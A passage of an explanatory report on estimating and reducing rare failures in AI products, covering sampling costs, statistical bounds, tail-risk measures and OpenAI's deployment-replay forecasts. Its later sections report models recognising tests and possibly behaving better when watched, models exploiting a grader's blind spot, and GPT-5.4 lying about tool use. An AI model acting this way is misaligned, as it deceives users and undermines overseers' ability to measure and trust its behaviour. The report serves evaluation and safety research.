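# Estimating and reducing the probability and harm of rare failures in AI products

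## What is being estimated: how often a product fails and how bad it gets

An AI product is a trained model together with the software, filters and rules that a company puts around it. Widely used products work as intended nearly all of the time, and ordinary testing is good at finding frequent failures. A tail event is an outcome so rare or so severe that ordinary testing seldom or never reveals it, such as a chat assistant recommending a lethal dose or an automated agent deleting a hospital's records. Banks and engineers who design bridges and aircraft have long had to estimate the risk of such events, and much of the mathematics that AI researchers now use for this comes from them.

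Rare failures are an urgent problem for language models, the systems behind chat assistants, because these models handle so many queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A behaviour that occurs once in ten million queries has almost no chance of appearing in a test of a thousand, but would occur about a hundred times in a billion.

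The two quantities to estimate are how often the product fails and how much harm a failure does. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm, following ISO/IEC Guide 51, on which many product-safety standards are based. It also draws on a 1981 proposal by the risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick, who described a risk by a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. The scenario is easy to leave out, and people who do so quote a probability without saying what event it refers to.

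### Three events between the model and an injury

Suppose a model advises a user to take twice the safe dose of a painkiller. A filter may catch the answer before it reaches the user. If the filter misses it, the user may distrust the advice, or ask a pharmacist, or follow it and come to no harm. An injury needs three events in a row: the model gives a dangerous output, the product lets it through, and it harms someone. Their probabilities multiply, provided that each is conditional on what came before:

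P(injury) = P(dangerous output) × P(let through, given a dangerous output) × P(injury, given that it was let through)

Suppose an assistant holds 10 million conversations a day, and its model gives advice that could cause serious injury with a probability of 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million) per conversation. That probability covers only the first event, the model giving the advice. If a filter stopped nine in ten of these answers, and one in twenty of the users who received the rest came to harm, the probability of injury would be 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per conversation, or roughly two injuries a year. The filter and harm fractions are invented, but they show how much the model's failure rate and the product's injury rate can differ.

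*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly distinguishes hazard, event and consequence, and generally treats a model's capabilities as the hazard. Measuring the hazard is relatively easy to organise because a developer can do it before release. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) argues that risk modelling must go beyond measuring capabilities in isolation and represent how harm arises among people, institutions and software.

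The middle event needs its own evidence, because a filter that stops nine in ten dangerous answers in a test may stop far fewer in use if the subtle errors that training failed to remove are also the ones the filter misses. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges, without giving a rate, that the company's systems had at times not behaved as intended in sensitive situations, even with safeguards in place. It lists safeguards in long conversations among the things the company was working to improve.

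Dangerous answers are worth recording even when they hurt nobody. Paté-Cornell (2025) notes in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that several near misses preceded the 2010 BP accident in the Gulf of Mexico, and that the crew hoped the well, which had not yet failed, would not fail while they were on duty.

### One expected failure a day

If each of n conversations fails independently with probability p, they all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this is close to 1 − e⁻ⁿᵖ. The assistant has n = 10⁷ conversations a day and p = 10⁻⁷, so np = 1. It gives one dangerous answer a day on average, and the chance of at least one on any given day is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63%. Over a week, the chance is about 99.9%.

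The expected number of harmful outputs is easily confused with the chance of at least one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million risk. In a footnote, it approximates the chance of at least one harmful output, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, by np, which equals 1. The expected number is 1, but the chance is again 63%. The approximation works when np is well below 1.

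Real conversations also differ in risk. Jones and colleagues give each query its own failure probability pᵢ, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), where Π is the product over all n queries. Suppose ten of the day's ten million conversations each fail with probability 0.1 and the others never fail. The average risk is still 10⁻⁷ and the expected number of failures is still one. The chance of at least one failure is 65%, almost the same as before.

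Clustering matters far more. A dangerous prompt could go viral on one day in a hundred and cause a hundred failures that day, with none on other days. The average would again be one failure a day, but the chance of at least one failure on a given day would be 1%.

Even someone who knew p exactly could not predict whether the product will fail tomorrow. Paté-Cornell calls this uncertainty aleatory, like not knowing how a fair die will land, and calls it epistemic when we don't know whether the die is fair. Methods for estimating rare failures aim to reduce epistemic uncertainty.

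### What the probability is relative to

The figure of 10⁻⁷ depends on the inputs and the definition of failure as well as on the model. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* writes a tail probability as P(C(M(x))) for x drawn from D. D is the input distribution, the assumed mix of prompts or situations the product will meet; M is the model; and C is the grader, the person, program or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. Most chat products add an output distribution, because the model may answer the same prompt in many ways, each with its own probability. Jones and colleagues use the term "elicitation probability" for the chance that a given prompt produces the failure, and the tail probability is the average of these chances over the input distribution.

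Developers often test on deliberately hard inputs, and the failure rate on such a test does not estimate the rate in use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports mental-health and emotional-reliance tests built around cases that existing models were not yet handling well, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Estimating the rate in use from such a test also requires knowing how often the hard situations arise. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania and that about 0.15% show indicators of suicide or self-harm. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculates that, with roughly 800 million weekly users, those shares come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These estimates do not measure how often the model answered those users badly. The percentages are also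 rates per user per week, so comparing them with a rate per conversation requires knowing how many conversations each user has.

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs in a test and the inputs in use. It can change the failure rate drastically even when the meaning of a request stays the same. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase harmful requests 25 times each, without any attempt at trickery. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, they estimated the probability of a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes at 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, almost exactly the assistant's rate. For the worst of the 25 rewrites, they estimated it at 0.28. The larger number was selected as the highest of 25, and the smaller one is an indirect estimate of a probability too low to measure by counting failures, but the two differ by six orders of magnitude, so the gap would still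 be large if the estimates were well off.

How often a product fails also depends on how it picks its answers. In the same paper, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests under greedy decoding, where the model always chooses the most likely next piece of text. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Under greedy decoding, a given prompt either always fails or never does, so the probability of failure depends only on which prompts the product receives. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses greedy decoding, so its probabilities leave out the randomness in a product that samples its answers.

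Graders also make mistakes, and when failures are this rare, those mistakes can outnumber the real failures. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 100,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day on the assistant's traffic, alongside the single real failure, and the measured rate would be about a hundred times too high. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* cautions that conversations about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking are so uncommon that small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers.

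A grader that misses half of all failures at random halves the estimate, which is tolerable at these scales. The Alignment Research Center is more worried about a grader with a blind spot, a class of dangerous outputs it cannot recognise. A capable model with information about the blind spot could cause harm through those outputs without any measurement showing a failure.

A worst-case bound avoids some of these dependencies. It is a limit that no input in a stated set can exceed, however improbable the input. For example, a bound might be that no request from a given list of forms can make an agent transfer more than $500. Such a bound requires a set of inputs and a definition of failure but no probabilities, so it still holds if the distribution of inputs shifts within the set. However, a single bad input in the set refutes it, even one that no user would ever type, and it doesn't cover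 inputs outside the set.

### The cost of direct sampling

The plain way to estimate p is to run the system n times and take the share of failures. This is direct sampling, also called naive Monte Carlo. Score each run 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A single score has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n independent scores has variance p(1 − p)/n. The typical error is the square root of that, and dividing it by the true value p gives the relative error:

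√((1 − p) / (np)) ≈ 1 / √(np)

In *Rare Event Simulation*, Beck and Zuev (2015) rearrange the formula to show that estimating a probability p with a relative error of δ takes n = 1/(pδ²) runs. For p = 10⁻⁷ and an error of 10%, n is a billion. For p = 10⁻⁴ at the same precision, the formula gives a million, which matches the "at least a million samples" that Morio, Balesdent and colleagues give in *A survey of rare event simulation methods for static input-output models*.

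Since np is the expected number of failures, an error of 10% always takes about 100 of them, however rare they are. For the assistant that means a hundred days of complete traffic, with a grader on every conversation, and by then the product has given a hundred dangerous answers. A test of 10 million runs has a typical error as large as the quantity itself and a 37% chance of showing no failure. A test of 10,000 runs will show none 99.9% of the time. (A count of zero still supports an upper confidence bound on p, though a loose one.)

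Relative error is the right measure because a useless estimate can have a tiny absolute error. If the true probability is 10⁻⁷, an estimate of zero is off by only 10⁻⁷. The direction of the error also matters. Parulekar and Liu point out that an underestimate can hide a real failure, while an overestimate causes false alarms and wasted auditing, and they argue that the penalty for each should depend on where the product is used. They study probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, where they consider direct sampling infeasible. By the formula, estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ would take 100 billion runs.

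Beck and Zuev stress that the accuracy of direct sampling does not depend on how many variables describe the input or on how irregular the set of failures is, so the tester needs no idea of what a failure looks like. Faster methods are designed to reduce the variance, but they require some such idea or an assumption about the shape of the tail. *Safe Start* (2026), a study of decisions under extreme risk, describes the ideal case, in which the variance of a single run falls from about p to about p², apart from a logarithmic factor, and the number of runs needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/p.

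### Measuring how bad it gets

Suppose a dangerous answer from the assistant costs nothing in 99% of cases, $10,000 in 0.9% and $10 million in 0.1%. The mean loss is 0.009 × $10,000 + 0.001 × $10 million = $10,090, and nearly all of it comes from the one case in a thousand that costs $10 million. Paté-Cornell considers such an expected value useful but insufficient, because a risk-averse decision maker gives more weight to the extremes than the average does.

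Finance has two standard measures of extreme losses. *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) defines value at risk (VaR) at level α as the smallest loss z for which the probability of losing z or less is at least α. Here the probability of losing nothing is 99%, so the 99% VaR is zero. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst fraction 1 − α of cases. Of the worst 1% of cases here, nine-tenths lose $10,000 and one-tenth lose $10 million, so the 99% CVaR is 0.9 × $10,000 + 0.1 × $10 million = $1,009,000.

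The 99% cutoff falls between two loss sizes. A 99.5% cutoff would fall within the block of $10,000 losses, and by definition, only the part of that block in the worst half percent counts. The 99.5% CVaR is $2,008,000.

The table shows how the measures respond when the largest loss alone changes.

| Measure | Largest loss $10 million | Largest loss $1 billion | Largest loss $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
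| Mean | $10,090 | $1,000,090 | $190 |
| 99% VaR | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 99% CVaR | $1,009,000 | $100,009,000 | $19,000 |
| Maximum | $10 million | $1 billion | $100,000 |

VaR does not change, because it ignores losses beyond its threshold. The VaR of a sum can also exceed the sum of the VaRs, which never happens with CVaR. For example, two independent dangerous answers from the assistant each have a 99% VaR of zero, but the chance that both cost nothing is only 98.01%, so their combined 99% VaR is $10,000.

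VaR has the advantage of being statistically steadier. Sarykalin and colleagues warn that CVaR gives an adequate picture only if the extreme losses have been estimated correctly, which is hard to do for the assistant. A company with records of 1,000 dangerous answers has a 37% chance of never having seen the $10 million loss, in which case its estimate of the 99% CVaR would be around $9,000, less than a hundredth of the true value. The maximum, like a worst-case bound, requires no probabilities, but the largest loss on record may be smaller than the largest possible loss. How to obtain a distribution of losses when there are few records is a separate problem.

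### Knowing a risk and lowering it

Estimating these numbers does not by itself change how often a product fails or how much harm it does. If a developer learns that p is 10⁻⁷ and does nothing, the assistant still gives one dangerous answer a day. Paté-Cornell separates risk analysis from risk management on principle. She treats the analysis as an input to management, and holds that the decision maker's preferences should enter only at the management stage. An estimate is useful when it helps a developer decide something, such as whether to release a product or where to spend the next month of safety work. It can also be part of a remedy, as when a developer trains a model to reduce its own estimated CVaR.

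A reduction mechanism is a change to the model or the product that makes failures less likely or less severe. It can work even when nobody can quantify the risk. A filter that stops nine in ten dangerous answers divides their rate by ten, whether that rate was 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁹. A spending limit that caps every loss at $100,000 cuts the CVaR in the table from $1,009,000 to $19,000 without changing the number of failures.

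Lowering the failure rate makes the remaining risk harder to measure. Once the filter has brought the assistant's rate down to 10⁻⁸, direct sampling needs ten billion runs to reach the precision that one billion gave before. Testers therefore tend to measure the filter on dangerous answers they have produced deliberately, but it may not catch the same share of those that arise in real use. The problem is worse if the same program serves as both filter and grader, because the measured failure rate after filtering is then always zero, even if dangerous answers get through.

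Many fixes target one known failure. In adversarial training, a red team (people or programs that try to provoke failures) searches for inputs that make the model behave badly, and the developer trains the model until it behaves well on those inputs. The Alignment Research Center lists three ways failures can survive this. Users may happen to enter inputs the red team never considered, or attackers may search with more resources than the red team had. A sufficiently intelligent model might also behave well whenever it infers that it may be in training.

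How much a single repair reduces the risk depends on how the risk is spread across faults. Suppose half of the assistant's 10⁻⁷ failure rate comes from one faulty answer about a common drug, and the other half from 500 obscure triggers at 10⁻¹⁰ each. Fixing the common fault halves the rate. Each later repair removes only a thousandth of the original risk, and a given trigger appears on average about once in ten billion conversations.

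General mechanisms, such as output filters, spending limits, or a rule that sends every question about dosage to a vetted database, act on failures that nobody has found yet. A repair aimed at a single failure may do so too, if training on that failure also improves the answers to similar prompts. To check, a developer can leave some known failures out of the repair and see whether they also become rarer.

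## Counting failures in tests and in real use

The simplest evidence about a failure rate is a count of failures in a set of conversations. For a rare failure, the count is usually zero, and how strongly that supports a low failure rate depends on the number of conversations.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a tester runs n independent conversations, drawn from the same mix that users will bring, and sees no failure. If the true rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester can reject every value of p that would have given the clean record less than a 5% chance. The largest value that survives solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05:

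upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the Clopper–Pearson bound for zero failures. Statisticians call it exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself rather than a bell-curve approximation. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the bound is about 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three.

Ten thousand clean conversations therefore put p below 3 × 10⁻⁴. For the assistant with 10 million conversations a day, that would still allow up to 3,000 dangerous answers a day. Claiming that p is below 10⁻⁷ takes about 30 million clean conversations (29.96 million by the exact formula), or three days of complete traffic. Measuring p to within 10% takes a billion conversations, more than thirty times as many. Such a bound is a simple statistical certificate, a guarantee that holds with a stated confidence.

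The 95% means that a product with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains. People often misread it as a 95% probability that p lies below the bound, but a probability for p requires some starting belief about p. Many statistical packages also report a two-sided 95% interval, whose upper end for zero failures is about 3.7/n. A tester who uses that figure needs 37 million conversations.

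A product is likely to pass only if its true failure rate is well below the claimed rate. If the true rate is 10⁻⁸, a tenth of the claimed rate, the product has a 74% chance of getting through 30 million conversations without a failure. For a 90% chance, the true rate must be no higher than about 3.5 × 10⁻⁹.

If failures occur during the test, the bound becomes the value of p at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing that many failures or fewer. A longer test is then needed to support the same claim.

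| Failures seen | Conversations needed to claim p below 10⁻⁷ at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30 million |
| 1 | 47 million |
| 2 | 63 million |
| 5 | 105 million |
| 10 | 170 million |

The tester must choose the row in advance. A tester who plans for 30 million conversations, sees one failure and then extends the test to 47 million gives the product two chances to pass. A product with a failure rate of exactly 10⁻⁷ would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

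### The case against testing for very high reliability

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before chat assistants existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight system allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure on a ten-hour flight, which gives a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. The first failure would take 1.14 million years on average to appear in tests of one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

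Testing can still take impractically long when testers repair the bugs they find and extrapolate from how fast the program improves. Butler and Finelli tried this extrapolation on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these probabilities and estimated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program was good enough. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the trend continues far beyond the data.

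Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that testing brings diminishing returns because faults that cause frequent failures show up and get repaired early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In the test records of a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time between the 40th failure and the 130th. Total testing time rose from 22 to 70 times the estimated mean at the time. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

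Littlewood and Strigini then asked what an observer with no prior knowledge should expect after a clean run. They gave the failure rate a probability distribution that represents ignorance and updated it on the evidence. After a clean run of length t₀, the chance of a further clean run of length t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 30 million conversations without a failure, the assistant has a 30/40 chance, or 75%, of getting through the next day's 10 million without one. Its chance of getting through another 30 million is 50%. Similarly, an observer must see a billion hours without a failure before the chance of another billion reaches 50%.

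Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but that a tester can run quickly. If a system receives one input a day in use and each test takes a tenth of a second, their expected test time drops from over a million years to 1.32 years. They thought this was little help for flight computers, which handle ten or more inputs a second. It is more useful for a chat assistant, because a developer can run many thousands of conversations in parallel, and the limit on running 30 million is the computing cost.

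The strength of the evidence then depends on whether the test conversations resemble real ones and whether anyone can tell which answers were failures. Littlewood and Strigini made much the same observation about software in general in their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test harness and the "oracle", their word for the grader, had become more important than the length of the test. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, arguing that the limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

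### What prior evidence contributes

Testers usually know how the developer built the system, what checks it passed and how similar systems have performed. Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with the test record, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible value of p before testing. Few people hold beliefs that detailed. Zhao and colleagues warn that filling in the rest of the prior for mathematical convenience adds unjustified assumptions, and that the conclusion depends heavily on them when testing finds few or no failures.

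Conservative Bayesian inference requires only prior beliefs that the assessor can defend. For example, an assessor might hold with confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal ε. Infinitely many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method reports the least favourable conclusion that any of them gives.

When the test shows no failures, the worst prior is simple. It puts probability θ exactly at ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal, and the remaining 1 − θ just above the rate p that the assessor wants to rule out. The confidence that the true rate is no higher than p is then at least

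θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose the assistant's developer aims for a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ and wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁷. The table applies the formula to different starting levels of confidence.

| Confidence before testing that the rate is at most 10⁻⁸ | Clean conversations needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 84 million |
| 10% | 57 million |
| 50% | 33 million |
| 80% | 17 million |
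| 90% | 8 million |
| 95% | none |

Strong prior evidence cuts the required testing by a factor of three or four. Weak prior evidence requires more testing than the rule of three, and the two requirements are equal at a starting confidence of about 56%. In the last row, an assessor who is already 95% sure of a bound of 10⁻⁸ needs no test to be 95% sure of 10⁻⁷, so the conclusion depends entirely on the evidence behind the initial 95%.

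*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also finds that high prior confidence could reduce the testing a self-driving car needs to a feasible amount. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), the conservative answer converges to the ordinary Bayesian one as the assessor's stated beliefs approach a complete prior.

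A single failure can undo most of this confidence. Zhao and colleagues extended the method to tests with failures, and their version requires a floor, the lowest physically credible failure rate. Suppose the assessor starts 90% confident that p is at most 10⁻⁸ and sets the floor at 10⁻¹⁰. After 30 million clean conversations, the conservative confidence that p is below 10⁻⁷ is 99%. With one failure among the 30 million, it is 15%. The worst prior now puts the 90% at the floor, where even one failure in 30 million would be very unlikely, so the failure counts heavily against p being below 10⁻⁷. An assessor who can rule out such low rates can make the result less harsh by raising the floor.

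For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest that prior confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem that stops the vehicle. Engineers can verify such a part by conventional means and look up how often similar parts that passed the same checks later proved faulty. There is no obvious equivalent for a chat model's medical advice. Littlewood and Strigini were sceptical of appeals to a good development process even for ordinary software. If a method has succeeded in all n attempts and we know nothing else about it, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). That is 92% after ten successes, and few developers have ten comparable products whose failure rates they know to be below 10⁻⁸.

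### Miles driven

Self-driving cars are an unusually clear example of counting failures in real use, because miles are easy to count and serious crashes are hard to overlook. Zhao and colleagues compare their method with a widely cited RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, who used classical statistics to calculate how many miles a fleet must drive to support a given safety claim. They assumed that each mile is an independent trial with a constant probability of a crash.

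Human drivers in the United States average roughly one death per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would need to drive 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is safer. If the fleet is only 20% safer, it will have some deaths, and by a rough calculation it would need almost seven billion miles for an even chance of showing this with the same confidence.

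Zhao and colleagues reported in 2020 that Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and was driving more each year. How much can be learned from a given mileage depends on the severity of the crashes being counted. The rates in this table are round numbers for illustration and do not describe Waymo's record.

| Event and assumed rate | Expected in 20 million miles | Expected in 300 million miles |
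|---|---|---|
| Minor crash, 1 per 100,000 miles | 200 (typical error 7%) | 3,000 (2%) |
| Serious injury, 1 per 5 million miles | 4 (50%) | 60 (13%) |
| Death, 1 per 100 million miles | 0.2 | 3 (58%) |

Twenty million miles of driving is enough to measure a fleet's rate of minor crashes well, but its rate of serious injuries only roughly. Zero deaths over that distance would still be compatible with a death rate fifteen times the assumed one. Even at 300 million miles, the death rate is uncertain by more than half its value.

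Some developers aim to be much safer than human drivers. Showing that a car meets a target of 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile, an example given by Zhao and colleagues, takes 30 billion miles without a death. The 10 billion miles that Waymo had simulated by 2020 would not have been enough, even if each simulated mile counted as much as a real one.

Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in how often human drivers take over from self-driving cars useful for planning a test programme, but argue against extrapolating it to support safety claims. Take-overs are a tempting stand-in for rarer failures because they happen more often. An AI assistant's developer faces the same temptation, since mildly bad medical answers are far easier to count than lethal ones.

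### Replaying old conversations

Before release, a developer has no user traffic for a new chat model but plenty for its predecessor. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses the old traffic to test the new model. The researchers draw real ChatGPT conversations at random, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. Graders built on GPT-5 then count the known kinds, and the share of bad replies is the forecast of the rate after release. Once the model is released, the researchers run the same graders on its real traffic to check the forecast.

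The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven categories concern harmful content, such as harassment or help with violence, and the other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as inventing search results. The sample excludes enterprise customers, API traffic and conversations with attached files, so the rates apply to only part of OpenAI's traffic.

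The researchers registered forecasts before seeing the outcomes only for GPT-5.4. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. For the earlier models, they reconstructed what the method would have predicted.

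The main result is that the replays were better than OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" tests at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common with the new model. The existing tests consist of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Where the true rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the existing tests in 7 of 13 (54%). These 13 cases come from three successive releases and include only harmful content. For GPT-5.4 alone, the replays were right in all four cases and the existing tests in two. Across all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the replays were right in 20 and the existing tests in 16.

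Three of the existing tests' six misses were in one category, extremism. Those tests had recorded no extremist answers from any of the models, so their results implied no change each time, while the rate in real traffic changed by factors of 2.5 to 18. When a behaviour is too rare to appear in a small test, the test cannot detect changes in its rate.

Predicting the rates themselves is harder. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, with the rates for the previous model, GPT-5.2, for comparison. All figures are per 100,000 replies.

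| Category | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use | GPT-5.2 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 12.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

The researchers had registered the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat the simplest guess, that each rate stays the same as for the previous model. The data did not support this hypothesis. The replays were closer in 11 of 20 categories, but their average score was no better (p = 0.66). They were closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Accurate forecasts are more useful in those categories, although nobody knows before a release which ones they will be. The replays did better than Challenging Prompts, in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but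 the researchers had corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes, and they caution against treating this result as confirmatory.

The largest miss was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was 21 times too low. To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own traffic. The model and the conversations were the same, so any gap between the replays and reality had to come from the simulated environment. Most of the large errors came from there, and with a perfect environment the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the cause was a difference between their sampling software and the live product's, and they have since fixed it. Until a later release confirms the improvement, a factor of 21 is the better guide to how wrong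 a single forecast can be.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and services that have since changed. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, the researchers had another model simulate the tools' responses, with access to the original session and the code as it stood at the time. When a model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without that access, the figure was 11.6%.

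Outside researchers cannot see ChatGPT's traffic, but they could replay WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data.

### Models that recognise a test

Replays also address a bias that a larger sample would not remove. If a model can detect that it is being tested, and behaves better when it does, the test will undercount failures.

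Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or tests. It labelled 5.38% of real traffic, 5.12% of replayed traffic, and between 98.9% and 100% of conventional tests as tests. The conventional tests were recognisable mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions. The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. They found such remarks in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of replays, 1.2% of one group of alignment tests, and 26.8% of another.

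This is good evidence that replays look like ordinary use to the model. It doesn't show how much recognising a test changes the failure rate. A model might recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, but the classification result doesn't depend on such mentions, and it also suggests that replays look like ordinary use.

### How far down replays can count

None of these measurements reaches a failure rate as low as the assistant's 10⁻⁷. The rarest of the 20 categories in GPT-5.4's traffic occurred 2.2 times per 100,000 replies, which is more than 200 times that rate. OpenAI states that in its experiments the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has about a 10% chance of containing an example, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they would probably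 miss such a failure. They propose skewing the sample towards dangerous conversations and correcting for the skew afterwards, which is the idea behind importance sampling.

The lowest rate that the audit for new misbehaviours can detect is higher still. The audit would have caught calculator hacking, the only new kind of misbehaviour the team knows of in the period, before GPT-5.1 came out. For GPT-5.4, the team registered the hypothesis that real traffic would contain no new kind at a rate above about 0.003%, and the audit of about 700,000 conversations found none. That threshold assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears at least ten times. On the assistant's traffic, a failure just under the threshold would occur nearly 300 times a day.

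### What breaks the count

All the bounds so far assume that trials are independent, the product doesn't change, the test inputs are representative of real use, and the grader makes no mistakes. Real tests violate all of these assumptions to some degree.

Dependence between trials can make a large test much less informative. Suppose a tester collects 30 million answers by asking each of 300,000 prompts a hundred times. If some prompts always fail and the rest never do, the test contains only 300,000 independent trials, and a clean record bounds p at 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁷. Dependence over time can weaken a test just as much. If all the assistant's failures come from prompts that go viral one day in a hundred, three days of live traffic have a 97% chance of showing no failures, rather than the 5% used in the rule of three.

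A bound on the failure rate also applies only to the version that was tested. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to become confident that it hasn't is to run the program for a long time again. By that standard, an assistant that changes every two days never accumulates the three days of failure-free traffic it needs. Zhao and colleagues let some of the old evidence carry over by having an assessor state partial beliefs about how the failure rates before and after a change are related. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) also points to work on staged release, in which a small early deployment limits the harm while its failure-free record provides evidence for a larger one.

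The way people use a product can change even when the model stays the same. In OpenAI's data, the failure rate for a typical category varied more within one release than between releases, though changes to the product's instructions may explain part of this. New kinds of use are a bigger problem for estimates because old conversations contain no examples of them. A clean test record remains correct for the traffic it covered, but it doesn't measure failures in these new uses. If 1% of the assistant's future conversations are of a kind the test never included, and they fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵, they add 10⁻⁷ to the overall failure rate, which doubles it if it was 10⁻⁷ before.

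Grading errors add to the work of establishing a clean record. If a grader catches only half of all failures, the tester needs twice as many clean conversations, 60 million instead of 30 million. No sample is large enough to bound the rate of failures that the grader always misses. If the grader raises one false alarm per 100,000 conversations, a person has to review and dismiss 300 false alarms before the tester can call 30 million conversations clean.

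Sometimes the record alone is not enough to tell whether an intervention prevented a failure. Salako and Muhammad discuss a monitor that can make a self-driving car brake. If the car brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one, or there may never have been any danger. To tell which, an analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking. A filter that blocks an assistant's answer raises the same difficulty, because nobody learns what the user would have done with the answer.

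Salako and Muhammad's main finding is that when records note a failure without its type, an assessor who tries to be careful by assuming the worst about the type can still make dangerously optimistic claims. For the braking monitor, the types are a needless stop and a missed hazard. An assistant's failure log should therefore record whether each error was a dangerous answer or a needless refusal.

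## Extrapolating from the most extreme cases observed

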